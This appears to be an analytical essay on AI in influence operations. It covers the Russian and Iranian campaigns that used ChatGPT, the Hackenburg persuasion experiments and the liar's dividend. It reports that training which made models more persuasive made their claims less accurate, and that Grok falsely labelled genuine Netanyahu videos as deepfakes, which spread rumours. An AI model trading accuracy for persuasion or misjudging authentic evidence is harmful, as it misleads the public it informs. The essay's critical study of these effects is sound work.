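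The operation's most successful trick took place in Peru. The operators claimed to have posed as a regional education authority and told schools in Lima to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet did report one such event, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). After a Polish outlet picked up the story, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera.

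Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) recounts that OpenAI rated the operation 5 on a six-point scale of how far a campaign spreads, its highest rating so far. OpenAI gave this rating because of the politician's response. The response shows that the story travelled from Lima to Brussels, but the politician may well have already held the same opinion.

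AI also did little of the work in this operation, the widest-reaching that OpenAI has exposed, which relied on paid human labour. The operators used ChatGPT mostly to write reports to their superiors, sometimes taking credit for events they had nothing to do with. They controlled a fake research centre whose Latin America-based staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Olga Lautman notes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (2026) that the operators paid these researchers salaries, and that OpenAI found more than 60 articles published through the centre. Many of the articles contained original research.

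The Iranian operation is more useful for comparison because its operators used ChatGPT in two ways. They invented seven journalists, polished long articles under those names and pitched the articles to editors. About a dozen outlets carried nearly 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026, and publication became more frequent after the 2026 war began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). One of the outlets had almost two million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian about politics and the war. The comments received few likes, views or replies. OpenAI rated the articles 4 for reach and the comments 2.

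Access to an established audience is the most likely reason for the difference, although the operators also put more effort into the articles. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI made the same point in 2024, saying that AI increases volume and improves translation but does not solve the problem of distribution (KQED's *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*). Good English can still help with distribution when an editor decides what to publish. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had made the Iranian operation's writing authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, something an Iranian operation would have struggled with a few years earlier. Good English mattered less at the American site Daily Kos, where one of the invented journalists posted in a community section that staff do not review beforehand.

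OpenAI can observe only what people do on its own service. Musser's cost model suggests that monitoring by AI companies adds little cost for operators who can switch to an openly available model, so the most careful ones may never appear in OpenAI's reports. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in how much blame falls on its product. Its judgement that the two operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age" still fits the details, but follower counts and likes do not measure what readers came to believe.

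### Persuasion in conversation

Kobi Hackenburg, Caroline Wagner and colleagues directly measured opinion change in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). They ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with an AI or a human who tried to persuade them. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants then rated the proposal again, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group who had chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

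The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. 43 of them returned for the second experiment after eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and studied what it would have written in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
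|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved opinion by roughly 13 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. The effect extended to behaviour in the fourth experiment, where the AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

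The AI's advantage came from the amount of information it could supply. Debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier and larger set of experiments, which tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message the model had written, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 per cent. These figures imply that the written messages alone moved opinion by about 7 points. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

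Research from 2025 also found that the training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate. Additional training raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, so a propagandist would not need one of the most advanced systems.

### From a conversation to a feed

Applying these effect sizes to social media posts would be a mistake. The participants were paid to take part and had to exchange at least two rounds of messages. Someone scrolling through a feed can pass over a post in a second. The recommendation algorithm may never show it to them, or may show it mainly to people who already agree. Sadek and Fulde-Hardy found that Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that imitates Western news sites, often failed to engage anyone outside existing pro-Kremlin communities. Hostile replies and competing posts may also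 surround a message in a feed, whereas participants in the experiments talked to one partner at a time.

Suppose a post appears in a million feeds and one user in a hundred reads it closely. If the post moves those readers' opinions by 7 points, as the written messages did in 2025, average opinion among the million shifts by only 0.07 points. An ordinary survey would not detect that shift, though it could still matter in a very close vote.

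The AI also loses its main advantage in the short comments typical of social media, which leave no room for 294-word replies full of facts. Still, it matched coached elite debaters when it wrote about 50 words at a time, so a propagandist could get expert-level writing for very little money, though getting people to read it would be harder.

The experiments resemble private messaging more than they resemble social media feeds. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations already use AI to hold text conversations with members of the public. Someone who replies to such a message is attentive, much as a participant in an experiment is, but can stop at any time and may distrust a stranger. For feeds, the missing evidence is a field experiment in which researchers randomly vary whether users see AI-written political posts and survey their opinions some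 weeks later. The researchers would need a platform's cooperation and a way to avoid spreading real disinformation.

### Does volume do harm?

Sceptics object that much research infers the harm disinformation does from how much of it there is. Evidence from the 2024 elections supports them. Meta concluded afterwards that AI's impact on its platforms had been "modest and limited in scope", although many experts had predicted serious damage. Wirtschafter also writes that AI content did not derail elections that year. Meta was judging its own platforms, but Sadek and Fulde-Hardy, who were not, also found the earlier expectations largely overstated. They still warn that campaigns with little engagement are "saturating the information ecosystem", but do not measure how this affects people.

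The same gap appears in work on the Iran war. Wirtschafter argues that Tehran hoped to weaken American support for the war by flooding social media with false images of Iranian success. This is a plausible account of Tehran's motives, but a long war could also reduce support by breaking President Trump's promise to end "forever wars", so a fall in support would not show that the images had worked.

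AI fakes can damage trust even if no single one persuades anybody. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a government can dismiss genuine evidence as AI-generated, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. Sam Gregory, who heads the human rights organisation WITNESS, warned in 2021 that authoritarian governments could dismiss real phone footage of state violence in this way, according to Carnegie Endowment (2026). During the 2026 war, some online investigators used AI-detection tools to deny that authentic images were real. Grok, the chatbot built into X, labelled videos of the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu as deepfakes, which fuelled rumours about his whereabouts.

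Counting likes and views would not measure this kind of harm, which both crude and convincing fakes could cause. The campaigns that Deibert and Rohozinski described in 2010 sought a similar effect, aiming to overwhelm and demoralise opponents more than to win an argument. But these cases show only that people deny real footage, not how often others believe the denials.

A survey showing that trust had fallen would not settle the question either, because it is reasonable to be more doubtful when more footage is fake. Researchers would have to show people both genuine and fake videos and test whether heavy exposure to fakes makes them worse at telling the two apart.
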